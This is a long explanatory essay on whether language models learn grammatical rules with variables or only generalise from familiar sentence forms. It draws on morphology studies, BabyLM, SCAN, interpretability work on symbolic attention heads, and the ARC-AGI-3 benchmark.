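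This conclusion is also too strong, because a system with a rule for new words and a memory for familiar ones would be more confident about common words too. The finding excludes only a rule that works without any influence from memory. With invented adjectives in -ish, where memory for the word cannot help, GPT-J chose -ness every time except for two adjectives under one prompt, where it preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity". A rule would produce almost the same pattern, and so would analogy, since the training text contains no nouns in -ishity.

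People also seem to use analogy here, but they seem to generalise over words, which is one step more abstract than generalising over each word's occurrences. When 22 native speakers chose between the nouns, the program that matched them best used analogy over types, meaning that it counted each word once. It agreed with their majority choice for 76 per cent of the adjectives in -ive and 64 per cent of those in -ous, compared with 63.2 and 50.3 per cent for GPT-J and only 44 and 40 per cent for GPT-4. Hearing "manipulativeness" a thousand times apparently influences a person's choice little more than hearing it a few times.

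The figures for GPT-4 need some caution. The researchers could not obtain its probabilities, so they asked it directly which noun it preferred, and direct questions can underestimate a model's grammatical knowledge. Invented words also have no correct noun, so GPT-4 was not wrong when it disagreed with the 22 college-educated speakers. But a separate test using GPT-J's probabilities supports the same conclusion. People find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts, but GPT-J gave rare words with recognisable parts lower probabilities, on average, than rare words without them.

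The study therefore gives the sentence-form account some support, since voting among stored examples is a clear case of handling new material by its similarity to old material. However, English has no strict rule here, so the study cannot show that a model lacks rules for tasks that require them, such as arithmetic.

### Whether classes or single words come first

Jian and Manning found no sign that GPT-2 small learns words individually and finds classes among them later, as one might expect of a model that relies on stored examples.

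They took real sentences and cut them off just before a noun, as in "Toby accordingly goes to the". At each stage of training, they averaged the model's predictions for the next word over all the sentences with a given verb. They then compared verbs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities P and Q are from their average M:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

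Suppose the only possible nouns are "family" and "airport". After "sell", the model gives "family" a probability of 0.8 and "airport" 0.2, and after "walk" it gives them the reverse. Each noun's average probability is 0.5, and the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.28, on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap). The model has learned a class when the verbs in that class diverge less from each other than from the verbs of another class. It has learned something about a single verb when that verb diverges from others in its own class.

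The divergence between verbs of giving and verbs of motion peaked around step 3,000 of 400,000. Verbs in the same class kept diverging from each other until the end of training. So the model learned broad classes early and added details about individual verbs for much longer. This is compatible with GPT-J's sensitivity to individual words, which the researchers measured only after training. But the two studies used different models and examined different parts of English, and nobody has followed -ness and -ity through training in this way.

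Jian and Manning also use "abstraction" in a weaker sense than critics of language models usually do. A model that expects a recipient after "sell the land to the" has learned a sentence form with a slot for a class of nouns. The finding is evidence against the idea that the model learns by storing one verb at a time, but not against the idea that it generalises over sentence forms.

Another of their experiments suggests that even grammatical patterns begin as local abstractions. In "the person that they sold the land to", no noun follows "to", because "the person" has already supplied it. GPT-2 learned this pattern for one class of verbs at a time, beginning at about step 950 for verbs such as "speak" and "meet", but only at about step 1,900 for verbs of giving. This may be because some combinations are more common in its training text.

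### The BabyLM challenge

In BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on a limited number of words. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two main tracks. The smaller limit is near the low end of estimates of how many words a five-year-old has heard, and the larger is well above the high end.

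The usual measure of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best results from the first three rounds. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It scored highest, with 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. A model with GPT-2's design, trained only to predict the next word, scored 75 per cent with 100 million words. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their combined judgements reach 96 per cent.

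These models learned a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but the comparison with children favours the models in several ways. Most of them went through their data between three and ten times. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words trains on a billion words in total, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers argued that children can return to what they have heard in memory, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. Since the 2025 round, the organisers have capped training at ten passes.

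The text also differs from what children hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), the share of child-oriented material in the official data rose from 39 per cent in the first round to 70 per cent in the second. But participants in the second round could choose their own data, and only about a tenth of the data used for GPT-BERT was speech to children. The 2025 winner at 10 million words used no speech to children.

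Language models may not learn grammar better from speech to children than from other text. Versions of GPT-2 trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations got the same BLiMP score as versions trained on as many words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. The scores may also match because both kinds of text contain enough of the common grammar that BLiMP mostly tests.

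*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 round. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the round's official tests, which include comparisons with people's reading times and with the ages at which children learn particular words. The comparison with children's ages could show whether a model learns in a similar order to a child, which a final score cannot show.

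### Grammar that children rarely hear

Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are compatible with many grammars, yet children reliably learn the right one. He concluded that they must have innate guidance specific to language. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The best evidence for it comes from patterns that children master even though they seldom or never hear the sentences that would rule out the wrong grammars.

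Yang and colleagues tested four such patterns:

- **Questions.** "The man who did read the book will leave" becomes "Will the man who did read the book leave?" The speaker has to move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, not the first one in the sentence.
- **Islands.** English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The clause "after seeing" is an island, a part of the sentence that a question word cannot come from.
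- **Reflexives.** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive has to refer to the girl, so "himself" is wrong.
- **"Wanna".** "When do you wanna laugh?" is possible, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

They trained small transformers on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech. They also removed direct evidence from these sets, meaning the rare sentences that distinguish the right rule for questions or reflexives from a wrong one. Before filtering, such sentences made up about 0.2 per cent of the total for questions and 0.07 per cent for reflexives. The test used pairs of sentences, as in BLiMP. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50. GPT-2 was trained on far more text.

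| Pattern | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | GPT-2 | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 38 before about 4½, then 80 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 55–67 at about 3, 78–93 at 4 to 5 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 58 at 4, 89 at 6 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 | adult-like by about 4 |

The researchers stress that at 10 million words the models scored above chance on all four patterns without direct evidence, but this does not show that the models learned sentence structure. The researchers also trained a program that only counts sequences of up to five words. On questions, it beat the transformers at every size, scoring between 56.8 and 60.7 per cent. It also did about as well as the transformer on "wanna" at 10 million words. At 50 million words, its score on "wanna" fell from 74.6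 to 5.8 per cent when the researchers put a few direct examples of questions and reflexives back into the data, so that test seems to depend heavily on which words occur together.

Islands and reflexives are better evidence of abstraction. The counting program stayed below 50 per cent on reflexives and reached only 63.9 per cent on islands, whereas the transformers did clearly better and improved with more data. Putting the direct evidence back into the training data did not consistently help the transformers, so they must have learned something about these patterns from other kinds of sentence, rather than only matching the test sentences to close copies.

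Children still appear to learn faster. They reach about 89 per cent on reflexives by the age of six, while the transformer reached only 73 per cent after 100 million words. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out with toys, while the models only compared two sentences, so chance is not 50 per cent for the children. The gap on questions is still too large to dismiss. Children improve greatly between three and six, but the transformers did no better with ten times as much text.

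The researchers also tried to help the models, for instance by training them first on strings of nested brackets or by guiding them with the grammatical structure of each sentence. These methods raised scores on general grammar tests, but none helped with all four patterns. An earlier draft, Yang's *Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?*, included a fifth pattern. English allows "this one with a straw" for a cup with a straw, but not "this one of tea" for a cup of tea. Transformers scored 52.7 per cent on this pattern after training on 10 million words and 56.9 per cent after training on 100 million.

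Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024) examined exceptions to the rules about islands. "Which book did you file without reading?" is acceptable although "reading" is inside an island, because "file" is also missing its object. English also allows "Which book did Anna buy and Ben read?", where the question word belongs to both verbs. A model that has learned only to avoid islands would get these sentences wrong, so they test whether it has learned the full rule. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 9.6 million words of children's conversations hardly exceeded chance on such sentences.

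Far more training does help. GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent on every type of item that Yang and colleagues used. It is also much larger than their models and received other kinds of training, so the amount of text may not be the only reason. It could have scored well because its training text contained nearly every relevant form, or because it learned a rule that networks can learn only from a great deal of text. Behavioural tests that use ordinary sentences can't easily distinguish these explanations.

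### What a model's success says about children

Bazin and colleagues name Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald among researchers who think that language models have refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. On this view, if a network with no built-in grammar can learn a pattern from text, a child doesn't need innate grammar to learn it either. Bazin and colleagues reply that the BabyLM results don't show this, because the models perform well on these patterns only after training on far more text than any child receives. They add that the models' failures with less text don't prove that innate grammar is necessary, since a better learner might succeed with the same data.

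Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, argue that even complete success would not refute Chomsky. Any learner needs biases to go beyond its examples, because the examples never determine what else belongs to the language. Training adjusts a model's weights, but researchers have also spent decades keeping the designs that did well on tests of language and discarding the others. Chemla and Nefdt compare this process to natural selection. A modern transformer may therefore have biases that suit language even though nobody wrote a grammar into it. To refute Chomsky, they say, someone would have to pick learners at random from those without any bias towards language and show that these learn language as children do.

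This is a good reason not to treat a transformer as a blank slate, but the size of the effect matters. Researchers choose general features of a network, such as its number of layers or how it combines information from different words. These choices could favour grouping words into phrases, and Chemla and Nefdt cite evidence that some designs do this more readily than others when the data are ambiguous. It is much harder to see how such choices could encode a specific ban on "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" If a transformer learned that ban from a child's experience, the result would still be evidence against the need for an innate rule about islands, though not against a more general innate preference for grammatical structure.

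The argument also applies to failures. If a model's biases differ from a child's, its difficulty with questions shows only that this kind of network needs more help or more data than a child does, not that children have innate grammar. But a model can learn an abstraction even if its biases differ from a child's, and whether it has learned one doesn't depend on where those biases came from.

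## Whether a network can hold a rule with variables

Small transformers learned something about reflexives from about as much data as a child gets, but their scores could not show whether they had learned a rule. An older debate is about whether a neural network can contain a rule with variables. If it cannot, a language model's successes must come from sentence forms or other statistics, however general they look. Even if it can, researchers have to examine the activity inside current models to find out whether they have such rules.

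### Systematic thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A theory of mental symbols explains this easily. If the first thought consists of symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged to represent who loves whom, a mind with those symbols can form the second thought just by rearranging them.

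Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a network which merely associates items with each other can't explain why anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". An engineer could build such a network to respond correctly to the first sentence but not the second. If the brain were a network of this kind, it would be a coincidence that the two abilities always occur together in people.

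They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but said that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would be only the hardware. This makes their position hard to refute by building a better network, because they can describe any success as an implementation of symbols. Whether the symbols or the network explains the thinking matters less for the dispute about language models, because a model that implements a rule with variables has more than sentence forms, whether or not its designers intended it.

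### A network that copies binary numbers

Marcus made the argument more precise in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He observed that people can apply a rule to any value, as when someone says that a politician "out-Gorbacheved Gorbachev". The simple networks that psychologists then used to model learning could not extend a rule to values outside their training.

In his example, a network has to copy a four-digit binary number. It has four input units and four output units, one for each digit, and it trains only on numbers that end in 0, from 0000 to 1110. When it is then given 1111, it outputs 1110, whereas people who have seen the same examples would answer 1111.

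The reason is easiest to see in a network without intermediate layers. The last output unit adds a constant, called its bias, to its weighted inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

y₄ = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If training uses the same logarithmic penalty as a language model's, each example changes a weight by this amount:

change in wᵢ = learning rate × (target − y₄) × xᵢ.

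Training then affects the last output unit as follows:

1. Every training number ends in 0, so the target for this unit is always 0.
2. The unit's output starts above 0, which makes (target − y₄) negative. The bias behaves like a weight whose input is always 1, so it falls with every example. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ fall whenever their digits are 1.
3. The last input, x₄, is always 0, so the change in w₄ is always 0. This weight keeps the small random value it started with, say 0.1.
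4. When the network receives 1111, the unit adds 0.1 to a total that training has made strongly negative, say −5. Its output is σ(−4.9), or about 0.007, and the network writes 1110.

The other three output units have learned to copy their digits, but they have their own weights, so training them doesn't help the last unit copy its digit. Adding intermediate layers doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the weights leading out of the last input still never change and the last output unit still learns only to give 0.

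The network's answer is consistent with its training examples, since "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits them as well as "copy the number" does. The example shows that this network, unlike people, has no bias towards the rule with a variable.

A small change to the design gives the network this tendency. Suppose all four output units share one weight and one bias, so that yᵢ = σ(wxᵢ + b). Training on the first three digits might raise w to 10 and lower b to −5. When a 1 appears in the last place for the first time, that digit's output is σ(5), or 0.993, and the network correctly writes 1111. The network now applies the same operation to every digit, which is what a variable requires.

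Marcus criticised neural networks that had no machinery for using variables, but he did not claim that neural networks in general were incapable of using them. He reviewed 21 network models of the English past tense and concluded that the more closely they approximated operations on variables, the better they performed. Some models approximated these operations without their designers noticing.

### A new verb in a small language

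*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the argument into a test called SCAN. A network had to translate commands in a small artificial language into sequences of actions. For example, "jump thrice" means three jumps, and "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, each with one correct translation.

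The researchers trained recurrent networks, which process a command word by word and were standard in machine translation at the time. They tried 180 designs in every experiment and trained each one five times from different random starting weights. The table gives the best design's average accuracy on commands that were not in its training data.

| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy (per cent) |
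|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8 |
| Combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3 |
| Combinations containing "jump" | 1.2 |

In the "jump" test, the networks learned that "jump" by itself means one jump. They also learned "walk", "run" and "look", both alone and in combinations such as "run twice". Anyone who knows this should understand "jump twice" immediately, but the networks almost never interpreted it correctly.

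The networks did much better with "turn left", but this had little to do with rules. Turning left is also part of the translation of "walk left", so they had seen that action in many sequences, whereas jumping occurred only as the translation of "jump" alone. Lake and Baroni compared the internal activity that commands produced, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. "Run" scored 0.73 with its nearest neighbour, "look", while "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest, "run". As with the last digit in Marcus's example, what the network had learned about other values did not carry over to the new one.

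Even the successful networks made errors that a rule would not produce. In one run of the "turn left" test, a network made 45 errors, all in commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

The networks did generalise, but gradually. When the training data included eight different combinations with "jump", accuracy on the rest was 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it was 88.4 per cent. A learner with a variable for the action would not need any of these combinations in its training data. The result is close to what the sentence-form account predicts, because each extra form made more of the remaining commands familiar.

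A small translation experiment had a similar result. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences such as "he is not daxy". It got all eight right when "tired" replaced "daxy"; "tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had themselves acknowledged that seeing "jump" only in isolation may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore tested new arrangements of words that the networks already knew, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not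 learn to build meanings by rule.

The design of the network also made a difference. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a recurrent network that handled syntax and meaning separately did substantially better on SCAN than other networks. The 2017 failures therefore depended on the design and training of the networks tested, none of which was a large language model.

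### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni proposed learning to learn as one remedy in 2017. A network would practise on many small learning problems governed by similar rules, and training would reward it for generalising to new problems. For example, "dax" might mean one action in one problem and a different action in the next. Memorising its meaning would then be useless, but the network could use a rule for combining any new word with "twice" in every problem.

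Six years later, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported that this kind of training worked. Baroni gives an example in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, written for ICREA, the Catalan research institution that employs him. A network that has learned "twice" and is then given the new verb "to tiktok" can immediately understand "to tiktok twice".

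*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* describes a study that gave people and networks the same tasks. In one, they learned instructions from a few examples, and in another they interpreted instructions with no fixed answer. The paper compares seven models. Symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people's behaviour, ordinary networks were flexible but not systematic, and only the network with the special training was both flexible and systematic. Devitt, in New York University's announcement, reports that this network did as well as people and sometimes better, and that both the network and people did better than ChatGPT and GPT-4.

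The network had a standard design, so the study is good evidence that networks don't need built-in symbols to combine new words systematically. But this network had practised the skill that the test measured, and success on such problems is compatible with local abstraction. The study does not show that ordinary training on text gives a language model the same skill. The poor results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 suggest that such training had not reliably done so by 2023, though newer models may perform differently.

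### The argument from fluent writing

Four years before the 2023 study, an admirer of Marcus's book who worked in AI argued in an online essay that networks had already met Marcus's requirement. The writer pointed out that GPT-2 could write long, well-formed sentences with correct agreement, irregular verbs and nested clauses. Either GPT-2 had the mechanism for combining parts into wholes, the writer argued, or writing well did not require it, and researchers would learn something important about language in either case.

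Marcus had objected that networks like GPT-2 had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. The essay replied that, by the standard of his own book, a network had only to implement operations on variables, even indirectly and in ways nobody could see in its design. It also presented newer designs, including the transformer, as the kind of innate structure Marcus had asked for.

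About a year later the writer withdrew part of this. Marcus had wanted engineers to build in knowledge of how language works, and nothing in a transformer resembles that. The writer also now thought it less likely that the transformer was specially suited to language, because larger models of an older type might do as well and transformers also worked on images and mathematics. The writer still considered GPT-2's fluency valuable evidence for linguists.

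The surviving claim, that a network can implement a rule without having been designed for it, is correct. But fluent text mostly contains familiar forms, whereas Marcus's argument concerns values that the learner has not met in the relevant position. By the essay's own account, GPT-2's answers to Berko's "wug" test were equivocal. Its fluency could therefore have come from rules with variables or from a very large stock of sentence forms.

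### How attention copies

Transformers have components called attention heads that can copy whatever stands in a certain place in the text, which makes it easier to imagine how a network could operate on variables. At each position, the network keeps a long list of numbers that represents the token there and what the network has computed about it. Attention heads move information between positions.

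A head computes a "query" at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" at every position it can draw on. The better the query matches a key, the higher the score for that position. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and its output is a weighted average of the values:

weight of a position = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

output = sum of (weight × value) over all positions.

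If three positions have scores of 4, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the output is almost a copy of the value at the first position. Because the keys determine where the head copies from and the values determine what it copies, a head can select a position by its place in the sentence and copy whatever token is there.

The best-known example is the induction head. If a text contains the invented name "Anna Velk" and "Anna" appears again, an induction head makes "Velk" more likely as the next token. A head in an earlier layer has recorded at "Velk" that the preceding token was "Anna". When "Anna" appears again, the induction head matches it with that record and copies "Velk". The rule is "whatever followed this token last time will follow it again", and both tokens are variables.

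This rule still depends on the same token appearing twice. It cannot complete a pattern such as ABA when both tokens in the last example are new, because they match nothing earlier. A network can only do that if it represents the roles of the tokens separately from the tokens themselves.

### A mechanism in three stages

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for such roles in networks trained in the ordinary way. They used the patterns from the disputed infant experiment, ABA and ABB, with random pieces of words in place of syllables. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an incomplete third, such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe". The correct continuation is "ks". Meta's Llama-3.1 70B was right 95 per cent of the time.

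The researchers proposed that three groups of attention heads do the work:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, detect which tokens match. At the second "iac", they give most weight to the first. They pass on mainly that token's place in the example and very little about "iac" itself, so the result is a marker for the role A.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They draw on the last item of each complete example, find the role A there, and predict that A comes next.
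- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the token that has the role A in the incomplete example and copy it, which gives "ks".

On this account, the model converts tokens into variables, continues the sequence of variables, and converts the result back into a token. Each group's place in the network fits that order, and so do the positions to which the heads give most weight. The researchers then tested the account with causal interventions.

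### Changing the role while keeping the token

Their main technique, often called patching, is to record a head's activity on one prompt and insert it while the network processes another. This required two prompts with different roles but the same tokens at the relevant places.

| Pattern | Complete examples | Incomplete example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
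| ABB | ilege iac iac; yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The two complete examples end with "iac" and "ptest" in both prompts, and the answer is also the same. The only relevant difference is that these final tokens have the role A in the ABA prompt and B in the ABB prompt. Yang and colleagues took the activity at those tokens from the ABB prompt and inserted it into the ABA prompt. This should change nothing if the heads represent only tokens. If they represent roles, the network should now treat "ks ixe" as the start of an ABB pattern and favour "ixe", which is not the right answer to either original prompt.

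They measured the effect on the network's raw scores for the two tokens, before it converts these into probabilities:

effect = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") after patching − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") before patching.

An effect of s multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by eˢ, so an effect of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped the tokens in the incomplete example. The table gives the approximate effect of the strongest single head of each kind, measured on prompts with ten complete examples.

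| Model | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none significant | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An effect of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, enough to reverse most answers. In the smaller Gemma and Llama models, a single head in the middle layers could have an effect that large. In the largest model, the strongest symbol abstraction head only doubled the odds, so symbol abstraction there must be spread over many heads.

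Removing heads from Llama-3.1 70B gave evidence that the model needs those with the largest measured effects. When the researchers removed heads in order of effect, starting with the largest, the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero. When they removed heads at random, or those with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

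Yang and colleagues also tested whether the markers were independent of the tokens. A simple program learned to tell ABA from ABB by the activity of these heads on one set of tokens. It was then more than 98 per cent accurate on tokens it had never seen. But the activity also contained some information about the tokens. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably carries out only an approximate version of their scheme. They suggested that this could explain why the content of an argument affects a model's reasoning, as it affects people's.

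The network detects whether the last item matches the first or the second, records the answer, and copies from the corresponding place. Anything that does this for arbitrary tokens is applying the rule to new values, even if a sceptic could describe the process without mentioning variables. Marcus said that simple networks could not do this. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have only ordinary sentence forms, which don't require two slots to have the same filler.

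Yang and colleagues think their findings support both sides of the old debate. Networks can acquire symbol processing without engineers building it in, but they seem to become good at abstract tasks only when they acquire it. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept the second point as a description of a network implementing symbols.

### When networks develop roles

The evidence so far comes mainly from one group of researchers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) extends this evidence, but it is not an independent replication because Webb took part in both studies. No other group appears to have repeated the interventions on the same large models. The closest independent support comes from *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), which reports that even a two-layer model can learn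 abstract templates, though that model was trained on sequences made from such templates.

Li and Webb trained networks from scratch only on patterns such as ABA and ABB. Most of the networks used the GPT-2 small architecture. They then calculated the average difference in activity between the two roles and added it at the third token, to turn A into B or B into A. They measured the flip rate, which is how often the network's answer switched to the one the other pattern requires.

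The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data, from near zero with 200 different prompts to 100 per cent with 100,000. Networks trained on few prompts had memorised them and failed on new ones. Vocabulary size also affected the flip rate, even in networks that did generalise. When networks first reached 95 per cent accuracy, the flip rate was 5 per cent with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. Two networks can therefore score equally well on new prompts but solve them in different ways, which is a strong reason not to infer the mechanism from accuracy alone.

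In some networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off, apparently because the networks had replaced a statistical shortcut with roles. Training on more rules may also help. At a vocabulary of 100, networks trained on ten patterns had a flip rate of 95 per cent, but these patterns were also longer than ABA and ABB, so the number of rules was not the only difference.

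One of their tests closely resembles Marcus's test with binary numbers. In training, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. In the test, these roles were swapped. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 failed this test, just as Marcus's network failed on numbers ending in 1. Networks trained with much larger vocabularies applied the rule correctly even when the roles were swapped.

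Attention was unnecessary for this. Li and Webb also trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain layered network that receives all the tokens at once and has no attention heads. With 10,000 tokens, its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs, and it made no errors on the test with exchanged roles. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

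This weakens the view that networks need a special design for variables, but it does not refute Marcus's calculation. His network had a separate unit for each digit, so it could learn nothing about one digit from the others. Li and Webb's perceptron represented every token by 64 numbers and used the same table at every position, including the output. What it learned about thousands of tokens in one role could therefore affect how it handled another token in that role. How the perceptron applies the rule is still unknown.

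The researchers found that variety had a similar effect when a network had to remember which attribute belonged to whom. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it had to answer "tall". This ability is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, because distinguishing "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" also requires a record of who has which role.

These networks all trained on up to five million prompts of a single artificial task, unlike a child's experience or ordinary text. They developed the symbol abstraction heads found in large models, but not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and they applied the rule to new tokens in another way. Although the study shows that varied data can produce roles in a network, it doesn't show that varied data is why Llama has them.

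### How widely a model uses the mechanism

Patching can show that a mechanism exists and that the network uses it on the task tested, but not that the same mechanism operates when the model answers a history question or solves an algebra problem. If researchers don't find the mechanism, the model may still apply a rule in a different way, as Li and Webb's small networks did.

Yang and colleagues looked for the three stages in 13 models from four families. Nine models, from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, had all three kinds of head and were almost perfect on the patterns after ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed little or no evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Marcus's doubts about GPT-2 were therefore more justified than his critics acknowledged, at least for this kind of rule. None of the 13 was a reasoning model, and all are small or old by the standards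 of 2026.

The researchers found the same three stages when they tested Llama-3.1 70B on two other tasks. One used letter strings, such as `i j k` changing to `i j l`, and the other used pairs of words with the same or opposite meanings, such as "rich" and "poor". But the letter strings followed the ordinary alphabet, so this result does not explain why models failed when testers shuffled the alphabet.

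If the model had one general mechanism, the same heads would matter in every task. For the ABA patterns and the letter strings, the heads' effects were moderately to highly correlated, which suggests that the two tasks rely on many of the same heads. For the word pairs, the correlations were lower and some were negative, even between synonyms and antonyms. The model seems to use the same kind of procedure in all three tasks, but with partly different heads.

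This is more abstract than sentence-form generalisation, because within each task the roles apply to tokens that the model has never seen together. But the model uses separate heads for different tasks rather than a single mechanism that works wherever a relation occurs, so finding a rule with variables in one task is weak evidence that the model will apply one in the next. Separate heads are not a defect in themselves, since a person who learned to recognise opposites and then had to learn to recognise synonyms with different brain cells would not necessarily reason less abstractly.

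## Judging success on tasks unlike the training data

Yang and colleagues could examine Llama's attention heads because Meta publishes the model's weights. The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 keep theirs private, so outside researchers have to judge those models by what they do. The most useful evidence comes from tasks with no close counterpart in the training data, where a system that had learned only sentence forms should fail. Some systems now succeed on tasks designed to be unlike their training data, but how much this shows depends on details that headlines tend to leave out.

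### What to check first

| Check | Question | Could sentence forms explain the success? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Were the problem or its solution in the training data? | Yes, if the system could recall the answer or adapt a close copy |
| Training aimed at the test | Did the developer train on many similar problems? | Yes, because a new problem may then closely resemble a practised one |
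| Harness | Does the software contain a strategy for the test? | Yes, if people supplied the strategy; no, if the software only provides memory |
| Attempts | How many tries did the system get, and what selected the best? | Yes, if a checker picked one lucky answer out of many |
| Cost | How much computing did the success require? | Not by itself, but a large bill can be a sign of many hidden attempts |
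| Verification | Who confirmed the result, and on which problems? | This doesn't bear on the method, but an unconfirmed success may not need explaining |

The number of attempts matters most when a program can automatically recognise a right answer. A system with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent try has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 tries (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). It could succeed by recombining familiar forms almost blindly and using a proof checker to identify the combination that worked.

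Targeted training is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a developer can prepare a model for a test without having any of its items. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, ran into this problem with its own puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation keeps the puzzles for official scoring private.

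Its paper on its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could get around this. The developer has a model invent and solve similar puzzles, uses an automatic check to discard the wrong solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that remains. After millions of puzzles, the model will probably have practised something that resembles a private one.

The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or its colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the foundation uses for those numbers. The model had evidently learned the format well, though this doesn't prove that it was trained on the private puzzles.

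### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games, in March 2026. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player must find out by acting and watching what changes. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as flowers. They assume only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

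The designers tried to keep the games different from each other and from existing video games. In one check, they looked for pairs of games that a single program could solve while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together, since such games probably had too much in common. This addresses the sentence-form account fairly directly, because a stored solution to one game should be little help in another with new rules. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

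The score depends on the number of actions, because a player who understands a game should need fewer of them:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the system took)².

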